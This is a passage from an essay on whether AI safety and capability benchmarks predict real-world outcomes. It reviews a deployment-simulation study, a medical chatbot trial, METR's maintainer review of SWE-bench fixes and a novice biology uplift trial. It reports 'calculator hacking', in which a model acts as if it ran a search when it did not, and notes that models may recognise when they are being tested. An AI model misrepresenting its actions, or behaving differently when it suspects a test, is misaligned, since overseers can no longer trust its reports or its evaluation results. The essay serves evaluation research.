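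More realistic tests would help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. So a model that knows roughly where it is being used could reasonably suspect a test, however carefully written the scenario is.

### Forecasting behaviour after release

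Williams and colleagues made one of the very few comparisons between safety results from before a release and the model's behaviour afterwards. OpenAI has a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The team asked whether a new model's results on these prompts predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common in ChatGPT.

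They compared this with a method they call deployment simulation, in which they removed the older model's last reply from real conversations and had the new model write one instead. Another model then graded the new replies for misbehaviour. The same grading model later counted misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Deployment simulation predicted it 92% of the time. The challenging prompts cover nine kinds of content and the study covers three forecast releases, so these percentages come from at most 27 cases. That is enough cases to make the difference impressive, but too few to estimate either percentage precisely.

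This is the most direct criterion evidence available for a safety test, and it is discouraging. If OpenAI had claimed that a new model was less likely to produce some kind of disallowed content because it scored better on the challenging prompts, the claim would have been little better than a guess. The prompts may still be useful for their original purpose, testing how a model handles difficult requests. They come from older models' failures, so a developer could raise the score by training against those failures while doing little to prevent new ones.

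For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The method also can't reliably find very rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. All the researchers worked for OpenAI and studied its models with its own graders, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

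### Medical exams and members of the public

Capability benchmarks need the same kind of evidence. Language models do very well on medical licensing exam questions, and developers and journalists often take this as a sign that chatbots can give good medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

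Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations and had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the answers in advance. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
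|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right action no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they read the full description. Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct.

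The team also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of licensing exam questions, to match the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% but people using it had a success rate below 20%.

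The gap between 95% and 34% is too large to be explained by noise, but the lack of a relationship is less conclusive. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for a brain haemorrhage), so their benchmark scores were noisy and would have correlated poorly with anything. Three models are also too few to show whether MedQA ranks models in the right order for public use.

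Simulating the human participants didn't solve the problem. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Simulated patients were also too consistent, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

MedQA may well be a valid test of medical knowledge, but a model can have this knowledge and still fail to help a worried person at home. The participants in this study weren't ill and may have tried less hard than real patients would, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

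### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified may not be able to fix 60% of the bugs in real software projects. The benchmark's automated tests have faults, and even a fix that rightly passes them may not be one that a project's maintainers would accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would accept such fixes.

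Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five models and said whether they would merge each one. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

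About half of the fixes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after this adjustment. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected fixes were poorly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem.

The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human fixes. The true approval rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points instead of at 24. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the automated tests. OpenAI's audit gives some reason to doubt this, although the maintainers in METR's study found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

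METR interprets the gap cautiously because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

Approval rates rose along with SWE-bench Verified scores as newer models came out, though perhaps about 10 percentage points a year more slowly, an estimate that changes with the choice of models. A higher score was therefore some evidence of more useful code. But it was badly wrong to read the score literally, as the share of bugs a model could fix to a project's satisfaction.

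### Biology scores and laboratory work

The relevant outside behaviour for dangerous-capability tests is whether a model helps someone do something harmful. Leading models outperform experts on some written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which has raised fears that a chatbot could help a beginner make a virus. But the questions are mostly short and written by experts, so they don't test manual skill or whether a beginner would know what to ask.

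*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

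Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out that the models made a difference. The ratio between the two success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. In a later analysis of all the tasks pooled together, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very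 large one is unlikely for these models and these users.

Like the patients in the medical study, many participants struggled to get information that the models could provide. Forty per cent of those given models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also contributed to the problem by often giving wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task.

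Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and more capable ones have come out since. A trained biologist might also get far more help from a model than a beginner would. Participants could switch freely between models, so the trial can't show whether a model with a higher biology score helps people more. To test that, researchers would need to give different groups different models and choose tasks that more than one beginner in 20 can finish.
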